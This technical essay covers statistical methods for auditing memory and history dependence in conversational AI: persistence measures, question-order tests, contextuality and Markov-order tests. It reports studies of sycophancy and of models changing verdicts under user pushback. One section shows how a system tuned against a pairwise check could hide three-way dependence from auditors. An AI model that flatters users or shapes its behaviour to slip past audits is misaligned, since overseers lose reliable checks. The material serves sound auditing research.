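Several recent studies measure how often a behaviour persists from one turn to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) examined refusals, factual errors and sycophancy using a framework they call History-Echoes. For each combination of model and dataset, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns and marked whether each reply showed the behaviour. Their measure, the trace, is the probability that the behaviour continues if the last reply showed it, plus the probability that it stays absent if the last reply did not. The trace is 1 when the last reply makes no difference and 1.6 for the assistant that repeats itself 80% of the time.

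Across three open models, the mean trace was 1.31. It was highest for refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets, and lowest for factual errors, at 1.12 and 1.13. In GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Simhi and colleagues did not test for refusals, the trace ranged from 0.99 to 1.40. Both models showed more persistence when the user suggested a correct answer than when they suggested a wrong one.

Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent, which complicates the interpretation. With this order, the memoryless system that refuses all questions about weapons could reach a trace close to 2. When they shuffled the questions, the persistence largely disappeared. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent context, but a memoryless system would produce the same result.

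A further experiment separates the two explanations better. Simhi and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B, asking it the same question after different kinds of preceding reply and comparing its answers. The two probabilities now add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, depending on the dataset. For refusals the sums are 1.17 and 1.05. Some carryover remains when the question is the same, but much less than the original figures suggest. The comparison is rough because the original figures average three models.

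They also calculated how much more likely a behaviour is after two consecutive turns that show it than after only one, and did the same for three turns against two. The differences were smaller than the effect of the last turn but still positive. This comparison involves three or four turns at a time, so it could detect an exclusive-or rule, for which the first difference would be −1. A positive value is harder to interpret in conversations that stay on one topic. Two refusals in a row are stronger evidence of a sensitive topic than one refusal is, so they predict a third even if the model has no memory.

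Other work uses adjacent turns to forecast how accuracy changes when a user keeps questioning an answer. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, gave older models a multiple-choice question followed by nine messages that all said "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". These models must use their history, because a memoryless system could not tell which question "Think again" refers to. The study could establish how far back the relevant history goes.

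He and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong. They used 80% of the questions to estimate how often right answers became wrong and wrong answers became right, then used these two rates to predict accuracy on the remaining 20%. When models were told "Think again" on a set of maths problems, the predicted accuracy at turn 10 was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they repeated the question to Gemini without any of the three phrases, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the phrases caused most of the decline.

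The close fit is not evidence that only the last answer matters. In any process, whatever its memory, the share of right answers at the next turn equals the share that were right and stayed right plus the share that were wrong and became right. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the two switching rates were roughly constant from turn to turn. *Markovian and non-Markovian dynamics in quantum and classical systems* (Vacchini, Smirne and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example from physics, in which a process with longer memory has exactly the same probabilities at each single moment as a process with first-order memory.

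Suppose a model never changes its answers to half the questions and answers the other half right or wrong at random each turn, with half the answers in each group starting out right. Accuracy is 50% at every turn, and adjacent answers match 75% of the time. A first-order model would predict that answers two turns apart match 62.5% of the time, but the actual rate is still 75%. The first-order model would therefore fit average accuracy perfectly but fail the Chapman–Kolmogorov check on the same data.

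Such a mixture is plausible here. He and colleagues set the models to answer deterministically, so the switching rates largely reflect differences between questions, and some questions probably have much more stable answers than others.

This affects the study's main measure, the accuracy a model would eventually reach if the questioning continued forever. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was repeatedly asked "Are you sure?", its accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but its estimated long-run accuracy is 25.8%. That estimate assumes that every right answer remains equally likely to change. If some never change, accuracy could level off well above 25.8%. He and colleagues could test the assumption with their existing data by counting how often answers two turns apart match.

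### Are the counterexamples contrived?

An auditor might accept the mathematics but doubt that any real system behaves like the exclusive-or assistant. According to Canturk and Breuer, Feller himself considered such processes pathological.

This objection has some merit. The pairs are independent only because the first two replies are fair coin tosses. If the assistant agrees 60% of the time in each of those replies, its third reply agrees 40% of the time when the first agreed and 60% of the time when the first disagreed. A pairwise test could detect this difference with 80% power from about 160 sessions, though a test of all three replies would still need only five.

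More natural rules also tend to affect the statistics on pairs of turns. Sejdinovic and colleagues give the example of coffee, which becomes sweeter only if someone both adds sugar and stirs it. If people add sugar half the time and, independently, stir half the time, then half the cups with sugar are sweet and none of the cups without sugar are. The link between sugar and sweetness shows up even if no one records the stirring. Likewise, an assistant that gives in only after both flattery and insistence would give in more often after flattery than without it, as long as insistence is common.

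Hernández, Zanette and Samengo (2018), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables*, show that exclusive-or is the only form that a purely three-way dependence between yes-or-no variables can take. Three such variables have eight possible combinations, so seven free probabilities describe them. The three average rates and the three pairwise statistics fix six of these. The only change still possible is to raise the probabilities of the four combinations with an even number of A's and lower the other four, all by the same amount, or the reverse. Anything that a complete set of pairwise statistics misses about three replies must therefore be some amount of exclusive-or or its opposite.

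Ordinary text contains small amounts of purely three-way dependence. Hernández and colleagues divided Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* into 512 parts each and recorded which of 400 words appeared in each part. On average, purely three-way dependence made up 11% of the dependence within a group of three words in Darwin's book and 13% in Russell's. It exceeded pairwise dependence in 7% of the groups in Darwin's book and 9% in Russell's. Hernández and colleagues think the main cause is the topic of each passage, which affects many words at once but was not among their variables. A hidden state in a conversational system could affect its replies in the same way.

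These results concern words in books, and the pairwise part was still larger in more than 90% of the groups. Hernández and colleagues also cite a 2006 study of nerve cells in the retina, in which pairs accounted for about 90% of the dependence. Pairwise tests will probably find some sign of memory in most systems that weren't designed to avoid detection, but they are less reliable for judging how far back that memory goes.

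Canturk and Breuer describe a situation that could produce an exact exclusive-or pattern without anyone intending to hide it. A city offers three vaccination appointments and lets people stop wearing masks after two doses. People who attend the first two appointments skip the third, and those who attend only the first go to the third for their second dose. In one version of the model, people who miss the first appointment attend the third only if they attended the second, so everyone ends up with two doses or none. If attendance at each of the first two appointments is like a fair coin toss, the resulting table is the same as the assistant's.

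If three quarters of people instead attend the first appointment, attendance at the second and third matches for only 25% of people, so a test of independence would detect a connection between the two. The Chapman–Kolmogorov check would still pass, because the chance of attending the third appointment is 50% whether or not someone attended the first. An auditor would wrongly conclude that only the previous appointment matters. This kind of error does not require fair coin tosses at every stage, so it is easier to imagine in practice.

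The objection is weakest when someone benefits from behaviour that looks random to a limited observer. *Modeling the Economic Interaction of Agents with Diverse Abilities* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2003) studies a seller whose customers remember different numbers of past prices. The seller could repeat the sequence low, low, low, high, low, high, high, high. Customers who remember the last three prices can then predict the next one with certainty, while for those who remember only two, it is equally likely to be high or low. Such sequences, called De Bruijn sequences, exist for every length of memory.

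The seller can profit from the difference. Suppose two customers value the product at 4 and 6, and each must pay 3 to visit the shop before seeing the price. With a constant price, the seller does best by charging 3 and selling only to the customer who values the product at 6. Now suppose the price switches between 1 and 5 in a sequence that only the customer who values it at 4 can predict. The customer who values it at 6 expects an average price of 3 and still buys every time. The other visits only when the price will be 1. The seller's average income rises from 3 to 3.5 per period.

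Neither customer is worse off in this example, and Piccione and Rubinstein call one of their models a "toy model" with no claim to realism. It still shows how an ordinary incentive can produce a pattern that people with short memories cannot see. The observer in the game theory paper *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* is more like an auditor. Two agents with limited memory try to coordinate their actions while their play looks independent and random to an observer who remembers only a fixed number of past moves.

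A conversational system would not have to plan this. If a developer kept adjusting a model until a pairwise check stopped flagging it, the adjustments would remove the pairwise dependence but could leave a three-way dependence in place. The colluding bidders in the previous section evaded audits of single bidders in a similar way.

An auditor who expects such adaptation can keep the choice of turns secret and change it between audits. In the price sequence above, the next price can't be predicted at all from the last two prices but can be predicted exactly from the last three, so the seller's strategy fails if the customer remembers even one more period than the seller assumed.

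## Question-order tests and what they leave undecided

The pairwise statistics so far have come from conversations that ask the questions in a single order. In a question-order test, the auditor randomly chooses whether to ask question A or question B first in each conversation. If the system is memoryless, the order makes no difference. Survey researchers have long used the same design on people, and their results show which statistics change with the order.

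### A poll with two orders

In September 1997, the polling firm Gallup asked 1,002 people whether US President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50% of those asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%.

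Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the full results for the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions (rounded here):

| Answers | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton is | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore is | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither is | 28.9% | 21.3% |

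In this smaller group, asking about Clinton second raised his rating by 5.3 points, and asking about Gore second lowered his by 9.5. But the share of people who gave different answers about the two politicians hardly changed, at 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other.

### Order effects and the QQ statistic

Let P_AB be the probability of an event when A comes first, and P_BA its probability when B comes first. The test produces three numbers:

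- order effect on A: OE_A = P_BA(yes to A) − P_AB(yes to A)
- order effect on B: OE_B = P_AB(yes to B) − P_BA(yes to B)
- QQ statistic: q = P_AB(the answers differ) − P_BA(the answers differ)

Each order effect is the rate of "yes" answers when the question comes second minus the rate when it comes first. The QQ ("quantum question") equality is q = 0. In the poll, q was −0.003.

Suppose a memoryless system answers yes to A with probability u and to B with probability v. These probabilities are the same in either position, so both order effects are zero. The answers differ with probability u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v in either order, so q is zero too. If any of the three numbers is reliably nonzero, the system depends on its history.

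An order effect does not show which part of the history caused it. A system that becomes more cautious after the first turn, whatever the user said, would also produce order effects. The auditor can check for this by asking an unrelated question before question A.

An auditor who samples replies needs about 600 conversations in each order to detect an order effect as small as 8 points with 80% power. The poll was too small to establish the QQ equality by itself, since its 95% confidence interval for q runs from about −0.06 to +0.05. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) provide stronger support in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, where they tested the equality on 72 question pairs together and found no significant departure.

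### Memory without an order effect

A system's answers can depend on its history even when all three numbers are zero. Suppose an assistant says yes to each of two questions 60% of the time in a fresh chat. Whichever question comes second, the assistant repeats its first answer half the time and otherwise answers as it would in a fresh chat.

| First answer, second answer | Memoryless | Copies half the time |
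|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 36% | 48% |
| Yes, no | 24% | 12% |
| No, yes | 24% | 12% |
| No, no | 16% | 28% |

Copied and fresh answers are each yes 60% of the time, so the second answer is still yes 60% of the time and the order effects are zero. The two answers differ 24% of the time whichever question comes first, so q is also zero. But they agree 76% of the time, compared with 52% for a memoryless assistant. The copying is visible only in the joint table, where a standard test of independence needs about 30 conversations for 80% power.

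In a poll, the same table would not show that one answer influenced the other, because people who trust one politician may also tend to trust the other. Fresh sessions with one AI system avoid this problem unless the provider sends different sessions to different models.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar bias towards earlier answers in commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as the model's own reply, then asked for the verdict again. A model that ignored its earlier reply would change its verdict as often as two fresh chats disagree. On questions where the models gave both verdicts in fresh chats, they changed their verdict at 53% of that rate when the inserted reply gave only a verdict, and at about 40% when it also gave reasons. Reversing the question order could not reveal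 this effect, because both questions are the same.

The joint table covers only two replies, so it can still miss the three-turn rules in the previous section.

### Why the QQ equality does not identify a mechanism

Wang and Busemeyer derived the QQ equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In this model, answering a question changes a person's state of belief, and the next answer depends on the new state. The model predicts q = 0 exactly, with no adjustable parameters. They argued that models based on ordinary probability do not generally make this prediction. The quantum model does not require quantum processes in the brain, as Ghose (2025) points out in *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing*.

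Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proved that simple copying also satisfies the equality exactly. Suppose the system copies its first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question afresh. The two answers can differ only if it does not copy, so

P_AB(the answers differ) = (1 − r)[u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Reversing the order swaps u and v, which leaves this expression unchanged. So q = 0 for every u, v and r. The order effects are OE_B = r(u − v) and OE_A = r(v − u), which are zero only if there is no copying or the two questions have the same rate of "yes".

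With first-position ratings of 50% and 68% and a copying rate of 40%, the second-position ratings would be 57% and 61%, very close to the poll's 57% and 60%. An auditor therefore can't use a QQ value of zero to determine whether a system follows the quantum model or copies its last answer. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* also proposed models with repeated choices to explain the human data.

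The order effects can rule out some explanations that q cannot. Copying of this kind moves the two rates by equal amounts in opposite directions. It can't by itself explain a 1996 Gallup poll about hostility between black and white Americans, in which the two rates rose by 12 and 10 points when their questions came second, while q was only −0.019. Across the human surveys, the size of the order effects was also almost unrelated to the difference between the two rates, whereas copying at a fixed rate would make them proportional.

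Satisfying the QQ equality does not confirm the quantum model either. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) gives an example of data that satisfy the equality but violate stricter equations that the simplest version of the model must also satisfy.

A nonzero q also has several possible causes. Suppose an assistant repeats its first answer on the second question 60% of the time if that answer was "yes", but only 20% of the time if it was "no". When it isn't repeating, it says "yes" to A 70% of the time and to B 40% of the time. Its two answers differ 26.4% of the time with A first and 38.4% with B first, so q = −0.12. A system that repeats its first answer more often in one order than in the other would also give a nonzero q.

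The messages themselves can affect q. Gallup's 1999 questions about admitting the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson to the Hall of Fame gave a q of 0.15, far more than chance would explain. Each question began with background on that player's gambling scandal, so people received new information between their two answers. Wang and Busemeyer had assumed that only the first answer changes the context for the second, so they expected the equality to fail here. In an AI conversation, a long first message also stays in the model's input, so q may reflect that text more than the model's reply.

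### What contextuality adds

In the terms of *Context-Content Systems of Random Variables* (2015), a film that changes how people later answer a question about bees has a direct influence on the answer. Order effects are also direct influences. In this theory, contextuality is a change in how answers are correlated that is too large to be explained by changes in how often each answer is given.

To make this precise, imagine a list of four answers for each conversation: the answers to A and B with A first, and the answers to A and B with B first. The lists must reproduce the joint table for each order. Each question's two answers must also match as often as its rates allow, so that A's answer changes between orders with probability |OE_A| and B's with probability |OE_B|. Whether the two answers differ can change only if at least one of them changes. Therefore:

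|q| ≤ |OE_A| + |OE_B|

Kang calls the right-hand side the order-sensitivity score, or OSS. If |q| is greater than OSS, no such set of lists exists and the system is contextual. For the people in the Clinton–Gore table, |q| was 0.003 and OSS was 0.148.

Dzhafarov and colleagues give an extreme example of contextuality. Each question gets 50% "yes" answers whether it comes first or second, but the two answers always agree when A comes first and always differ when B comes first. OSS is then 0 and |q| is 1. A short program could do this by copying its first answer in one order and reversing it in the other, so a contextual result can come from ordinary memory.

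The criterion is not needed to detect history dependence, because any reliable nonzero q already rules out a memoryless system. A contextual result would also show that changes in the separate answer rates cannot account for the whole effect of question order.

When Dzhafarov and colleagues applied the criterion to 73 pairs of survey questions, only six estimates exceeded the limit, and chance could explain all six. *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018) describes a later experiment, "Snow Queen", as the first clear evidence of contextuality in human behaviour.

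### Committing each possible first answer

A pollster learns only the answers that people happen to give. Some language models also reveal the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), which allows an auditor to calculate the joint table without sampling. Kang's protocol has four steps:

1. Ask question A and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
2. Write "yes" into the conversation as the model's own reply, ask question B, and read the probabilities again.
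3. Replace that reply with "no" and ask question B again.
4. Do the same with B first.

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the joint table. The copying assistant above says "yes" to A with probability 0.6 and, after a "yes" to A, says "yes" to B with probability 0.8, so it says "yes" to both with probability 0.48. Measuring A and B in separate chats and multiplying their "yes" rates would give 0.36, because that calculation assumes the answers are independent.

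The protocol also covers rare first answers. If a model's first answer is "no" once in 1,000 conversations, an auditor who relies on sampling needs about that many to see one case. Kang's method directly measures what follows that answer.

Steps 2 and 3 already form a replay test, which detects history dependence more directly than the order effects or q do. For the copying assistant, the probability of "yes" to B is 80% after a "yes" and 30% after a "no".

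Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, made this comparison in 22 open models with 3,600 pairs of questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess a game?". Changing the first answer affected the second in every model. The average change in the probability of "yes", ignoring its direction, ranged from 6 percentage points in two models to 71 in another.

The direction of the order effect also varied. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for every pair, as it would if the model were copying its earlier answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for only 19% of pairs. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Kang tested, the share was 12% when the system prompt asked for a survey respondent's answers and 81% when it asked for a helpful assistant's. An auditor who measures the direction under one system prompt can't assume that it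 will be the same under another.

### Near-deterministic answers and label effects

Kang tried the protocol on that one 4-billion-parameter model with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed, and five were new. Kang counted a pair as saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. When Kang asked the model to answer as an average American in the year of the survey, seven of eight pairs remained saturated.

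Saturation undermines the comparison with human surveys, in which answers vary from person to person, but it interferes less with detecting memory. OSS was above 0.3 for 14 of the 18 pairs, whereas a memoryless model would score zero. Chance can't explain scores of this size because the protocol calculates the probabilities instead of sampling replies.

The other four pairs scored 0.025 or less, and these scores are harder to interpret. A model may be so sure of an answer that an earlier reply moves its probability only from 99.9% to 99.0%. Armstrong measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of giving an answer and the probability of not giving it. Log-odds show such a shift clearly, but a user would notice a different answer in fewer than one conversation in 100.

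The pair that Kang labels s1-07 shows why an auditor should report the order effects and the joint table along with q:

| Order | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 38.7% | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| B first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The answers to A and B always match in both orders, so q is zero and the pair satisfies the QQ equality. But the rate of "yes" to A falls by 38.7 points when A comes second, and the rate of "yes" to B rises by the same amount when B comes second. The model's answers clearly depend on its history, which an auditor who looked only at q would miss. OSS is 0.77, so the pair is well within the limit for contextuality.

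The table for s1-07 averages two versions of the test. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to reply with A or B, and each message explained what the letters meant. Kang ran these pairs once with each assignment of letters to answers. For s1-07, OSS was 1.36 with one assignment and 0.19 with the other, so most of the apparent order effect depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

Kang treated the QQ equality as satisfied if q was within 0.02 of zero. Swapping the letters changed the result for four of the 13 pairs. For a pair about the honesty of two American politicians, q was −0.56 with one letter assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average, +0.18, is far from both.

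Averaging can also create false signs of memory. Suppose a memoryless model always answers yes to both questions with one assignment and no to both with the other. The combined table is half "yes, yes" and half "no, no", as if the model always copied its first answer. The auditor should test for independence separately within each assignment. The order effects and q don't have this problem, because for a memoryless model they are zero in each assignment and so zero on average.

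Besides changing the letters, a test can reverse the question. Huang and Zhang asked models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model should say yes to exactly one of these. When a user pushed back, the models shifted towards "no" in both versions, even though "no" expresses opposite verdicts on the two questions.

Kang found no definite case of contextuality in the 18 pairs, 13 with letters and five without, although two remained undecided. Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the QQ equality. These violations don't point to a common mechanism, since asymmetric copying, label effects and sudden switches between near-certain answers can all produce them.

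Larger models also give very consistent answers. Huang and Zhang had 11 commercial models judge 240 moral scenarios, and on most scenarios a model gave the same verdict in all 21 fresh chats. The conversation can still influence these verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 5, a user's fairly confident contrary opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 17.5 percentage points on scenarios where all 21 verdicts had agreed, and by 92 points on ten scenarios where at least four had gone against the majority. These results suggest that an auditor with a limited budget should first find questions that the system answers differently across fresh chats.

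### A contextuality audit of business decisions

In *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing*, Tuan (2026) looked for contextuality in decisions that a company might delegate to a model. The test has four yes-or-no questions about a proposed action, covering permission, risk, escalation and whether the evidence is ready. Each question is paired with two others in turn to see whether its answer changes with the pairing. Two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, each judged four invented cases under two sets of instructions, with 12 responses for each pairing.

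The contextuality score was zero in all 16 combinations of model, case and instructions, even though some answers changed considerably. In one insurance case, Gemma's rates of "yes" shifted by a total of 92 percentage points across the four questions. An earlier version of the analysis gave this case a positive score because it subtracted only half of the direct influence. The corrected calculation subtracts all of that influence.

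These zeros are weak evidence that the models are not contextual. In every pairing, at least one of the two answers was the same in all 12 responses, and Tuan proves that one constant answer forces the score to zero. An answer with a true probability of 10% would be absent from 12 responses 28% of the time. The proof also applies to tests with two questions, so saturation made a contextual result unlikely in Kang's study too.

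The order effects in Kang's study are evidence of history dependence because Kang put the first question and its answer in an earlier turn. Tuan's models, however, answered both questions of a pair in one response, so changing a question's partner also changed the current message. A memoryless system could therefore show the same shifts.

More responses would make a contextuality test more informative, but it would need a large number of them. In simulations with 8,192 responses for each of the four pairings (32,768 per system), Tuan's cautious method still left a margin of error of 0.23 on a score that runs from 0 to 1.

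## Testing recorded conversations for longer memory

A question-order test involves only two replies, so it can't show how far back a system's memory reaches. Longer conversations can, and auditors often already have logs of them. Statisticians have developed tests that compare how well shorter and longer histories predict the next reply. These tests work well on long records with few kinds of reply, but ordinary differences between conversations can produce the same results as memory.

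### Comparing one order of memory with the next

The auditor first sorts the replies into m categories, such as agreeing (A) and disagreeing (D). Testing order-k memory against order k + 1 then takes three steps:

1. Count how often each category x follows each sequence w of k + 1 replies. Call this count n(w, x).
2. Use the counts to estimate the probability of each next reply twice, once from the last k + 1 replies and once from only the last k.
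3. Calculate the likelihood ratio statistic, G² = 2 Σ n(w, x) ln[p(x | last k + 1 replies) / p(x | last k replies)].

G² is large when the extra reply improves the predictions. If the system has order-k memory, any improvement is due to chance, and with enough data G² follows a chi-squared distribution. The shape of this distribution depends on its degrees of freedom, which here are the extra probabilities that the longer memory requires. There are m^k possible sequences of k replies, and each needs m − 1 probabilities for the next reply, since the last one follows from the others. Going from order k to order k + 1 therefore adds

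m^(k+1)(m − 1) − m^k(m − 1) = m^k(m − 1)²

Suppose an auditor has 200 sessions of three replies each and has kept only the labels:

| First two replies | Third reply A | Third reply D |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 73 | 9 |
| D, A | 9 | 9 |
| A, D | 9 | 9 |
| D, D | 9 | 73 |

The third reply was an agreement in 82 of the 100 sessions where the second was an agreement. That rate was 89% when the first reply was also an agreement and 50% when it was a disagreement. G² is 25.2 with two degrees of freedom, above the threshold of 6.0 for rejecting first-order memory, in which only the previous reply matters, at the 5% level. With a pattern this strong, about 80 sessions would give 80% power.

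The amount of data needed rises quickly with the order. With two categories, order-five memory has 32 free probabilities, but with four categories it has 3,072 (4⁵ × 3), and testing it against order six adds 9,216. Accounting for the user's messages increases the number further. With three kinds of message and two kinds of reply, a full model has 18 free probabilities at order one, 108 at order two and 648 at order three.

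*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) describes the same problem in a method that uses transition counts to tell machine-written text from human writing. Higher orders performed worse than the first order because most of the longer sequences were too rare to count reliably.

### Exact tests for shorter records

The chi-squared approximation can cause many false alarms when data are scarce. Pethel and Hahs (2013), in *Exact test for Markov order*, avoid the approximation by comparing the real record with artificial ones. To test whether memory is first-order, they generate records that have the same first and last replies as the real one and contain each adjacent pair of replies the same number of times. If the system has first-order memory, all these records are equally likely. The p-value is the share of them that show at least as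 much second-order structure as the real record.

For example, the record 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 is one of 80 that start with 0, end with 1 and contain each adjacent pair the same number of times. Longer records have too many alternatives to list, so Pethel and Hahs sample them at random with equal probability. For higher orders, they match the counts of longer sequences instead of pairs.

They tested the method on simulated processes with four categories, aiming for 5% false alarms:

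| Order tested | Length of record | False alarms, chi-squared | False alarms, exact | Power, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6% | 4% | 98% |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 5% | 96% |
| 3 | 200 | 22% | 5% | 99% |
| 4 | 400 | 74% | 5% | 99% |

The exact test had a power of only 3% at order four with 100 observations. Pethel and Hahs deliberately simulated strong memory, so detecting weaker memory would require longer records. Few chats contain 100 turns, but an auditor can generate artificial versions of each conversation separately and add up the results across conversations.

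### Memory longer than the record

A system could be memoryless for ten turns and then copy its first reply at turn 11. Its ten-turn conversations would have the same distribution as those of an otherwise identical system that stays memoryless. By the equal-distribution argument, no test on ten-turn conversations can tell the two apart.

A single very long record has a similar limit. *On Classifying Processes* (Morvai and Weiss, 2005) considers processes whose statistics don't change over time. For any such process and any length N, a second process with memory of at most N replies gives every stretch of N replies exactly the same probability. Each reply in the second process depends on the previous N replies as it does in the original, and on nothing earlier.

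For any process, there is also one with no finite order that gives stretches of N replies nearly the same probabilities. Morvai and Weiss construct it by repeating a long, typical stretch of the original and inserting a short marker and one reply from a process with unlimited memory between copies. The insertions are too rare to have much effect on stretches of N replies. A record of N replies therefore can't establish whether memory is finite or unlimited.

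They use these two constructions to defeat any rule for deciding whether a process has some finite order:

1. Start with coin tosses and lengthen the record until the rule almost certainly gives the answer "finite".
2. Switch to a process with unlimited memory that is nearly identical up to that length, and lengthen the record until the answer is almost certainly "not finite".
3. Switch back to a process of finite order, and keep alternating with smaller and smaller changes.

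The processes converge to a single process for which the rule never settles on an answer.

Auditors can still test whether the order is within a specific limit. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) shows that for any fixed k, a consistent test exists for the hypothesis that the order is at most k. Morvai and Weiss's *Order Estimation of Markov Chains* (2005) gives a procedure that estimates the order directly. It chooses the smallest k for which looking further back never changes the estimated probability of the next reply by more than a small threshold. As the record grows, the threshold shrinks and the estimate settles on the true order, or grows without limit if no finite order exists.

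The auditor never knows when the estimate has settled, because an estimate of seven could be final or could keep growing without limit. The procedure can also miss rare triggers. With one permitted choice of settings and 10,000 replies, the threshold is 10 percentage points, and the procedure ignores any sequence that occurs 251 times or fewer in the second half of the record.

The choice of categories can also create apparent memory of unlimited length. Suppose an assistant gives either a plain answer or a warning, and always follows a warning with a referral to an expert. After a plain answer or a referral, it chooses between a plain answer and a warning by tossing a coin. Each reply depends only on the one before it, so the memory is first-order. But if the auditor records only whether each reply is plain, warnings and referrals look the same, and together they form runs of even length.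 Predicting the next reply then requires knowing whether the current run's length so far is odd or even. Because a run can be arbitrarily long, no finite order fits. This is a version of an example in *On Classifying Processes*.

### The claim that history dependence is undecidable

Caie and Blohm (2024), in *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships*, make the stronger claim that history dependence is "computationally undecidable" in open systems, which exchange information with their surroundings. Suppose an experimenter records 100 sequences of zeros and ones and concludes that the source is random. Someone can always design a deterministic machine that produces exactly those sequences. Another 100 experiments will refute that machine, but a new machine can then account for all the results so far, and so on without end. Caie and Blohm compare this regress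 to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

Caie and Blohm's argument correctly shows that finite data fit many explanations, but it doesn't establish undecidability in Turing's sense. That would require a precisely defined yes-or-no problem and a proof that no algorithm solves it, whereas they give an informal analogy. Each machine in their example makes a prediction that the next experiment can refute, so the regress is compatible with ordinary scientific testing. Morvai and Weiss's results are more precise. They rule out a general test for finite memory but allow tests of any particular order.

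The example also contrasts random with deterministic behaviour, which is a different distinction from memoryless versus history-dependent. A machine that plays back a fixed list is deterministic, but nothing the user or the machine has said changes its next output.

Caie and Blohm accept that an experimenter can test history dependence in an isolated system by controlling its inputs. A language model with fixed weights is close to isolated if the auditor supplies its entire input. A consumer product with stored memories, web search and unannounced updates is much less isolated. An auditor who has only the product's logs can't control its inputs, so Caie and Blohm's warning about unmeasured influences applies fully.

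### When differences between conversations look like memory

A memoryless assistant could have produced the 200 sessions in the first table. Suppose half the users ask it to confirm well-known facts, and it agrees 90% of the time. The other half ask it to confirm conspiracy theories, and it agrees 10% of the time. Overall, it agrees in 50% of replies. The probability that it agrees twice in a row is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, and the probability that it agrees three times in a row is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 0.365. After agreeing in one reply, it therefore agrees in the next 0.41/0.5 = 82% of the time. After agreeing in two successive replies, it agrees in the next 0.365/0.41 = 89% of the time.

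These rates match the table exactly, even though no reply depends on an earlier one. Each past agreement only adds evidence about which kind of user is asking, so with enough data the likelihood ratio test will reject every finite order.

The economist Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, studied the same problem in employment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman calls this true state dependence if unemployment itself changes a person's prospects. It is spurious state dependence if people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways and past unemployment merely reveals those differences. Heckman illustrates the possibilities with people drawing red and black balls from urns:

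| Urns | Equivalent for an assistant | Earlier replies predict later ones | Earlier replies affect later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All urns are the same, and people put the balls back | The same chance of agreement in every reply | No | No |
| Each person has a different urn | The chance of agreement depends on the conversation's topic | Yes | No |
| Drawing a red ball adds more red balls | Each agreement makes the next more likely | Yes | Yes |
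| The contents change at random, whatever the person draws | The topic drifts during the conversation | Yes, especially recent ones | No |

Heckman found that among married women beyond childbearing age, past employment affected current employment. But methods that didn't properly account for differences between the women greatly overstated the effect. Those differences also changed gradually over time, as in the fourth row, so giving each woman a fixed probability of working wasn't enough to account for them.

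A mixture of this kind may affect *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposing views on a decision and had them argue for ten rounds. They tried three ways to predict the share of conversations in agreement at each turn. The average error was 12.22 percentage points with a constant rate, 7.06 with a first-order model and 6.26 with a second-order model. They used the first-order model from then on because it was simpler than the second-order model and almost as accurate.

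As with the forecasts by He and colleagues, a close fit to average rates can't establish that only the previous turn matters. These models also answered deterministically, so the conversations differed mainly in their scenarios and assigned views. Some combinations may lead to quick agreement and others to none. A likelihood ratio test on the individual conversations would detect this mixture but would not distinguish it from longer memory.

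### The shuffle test

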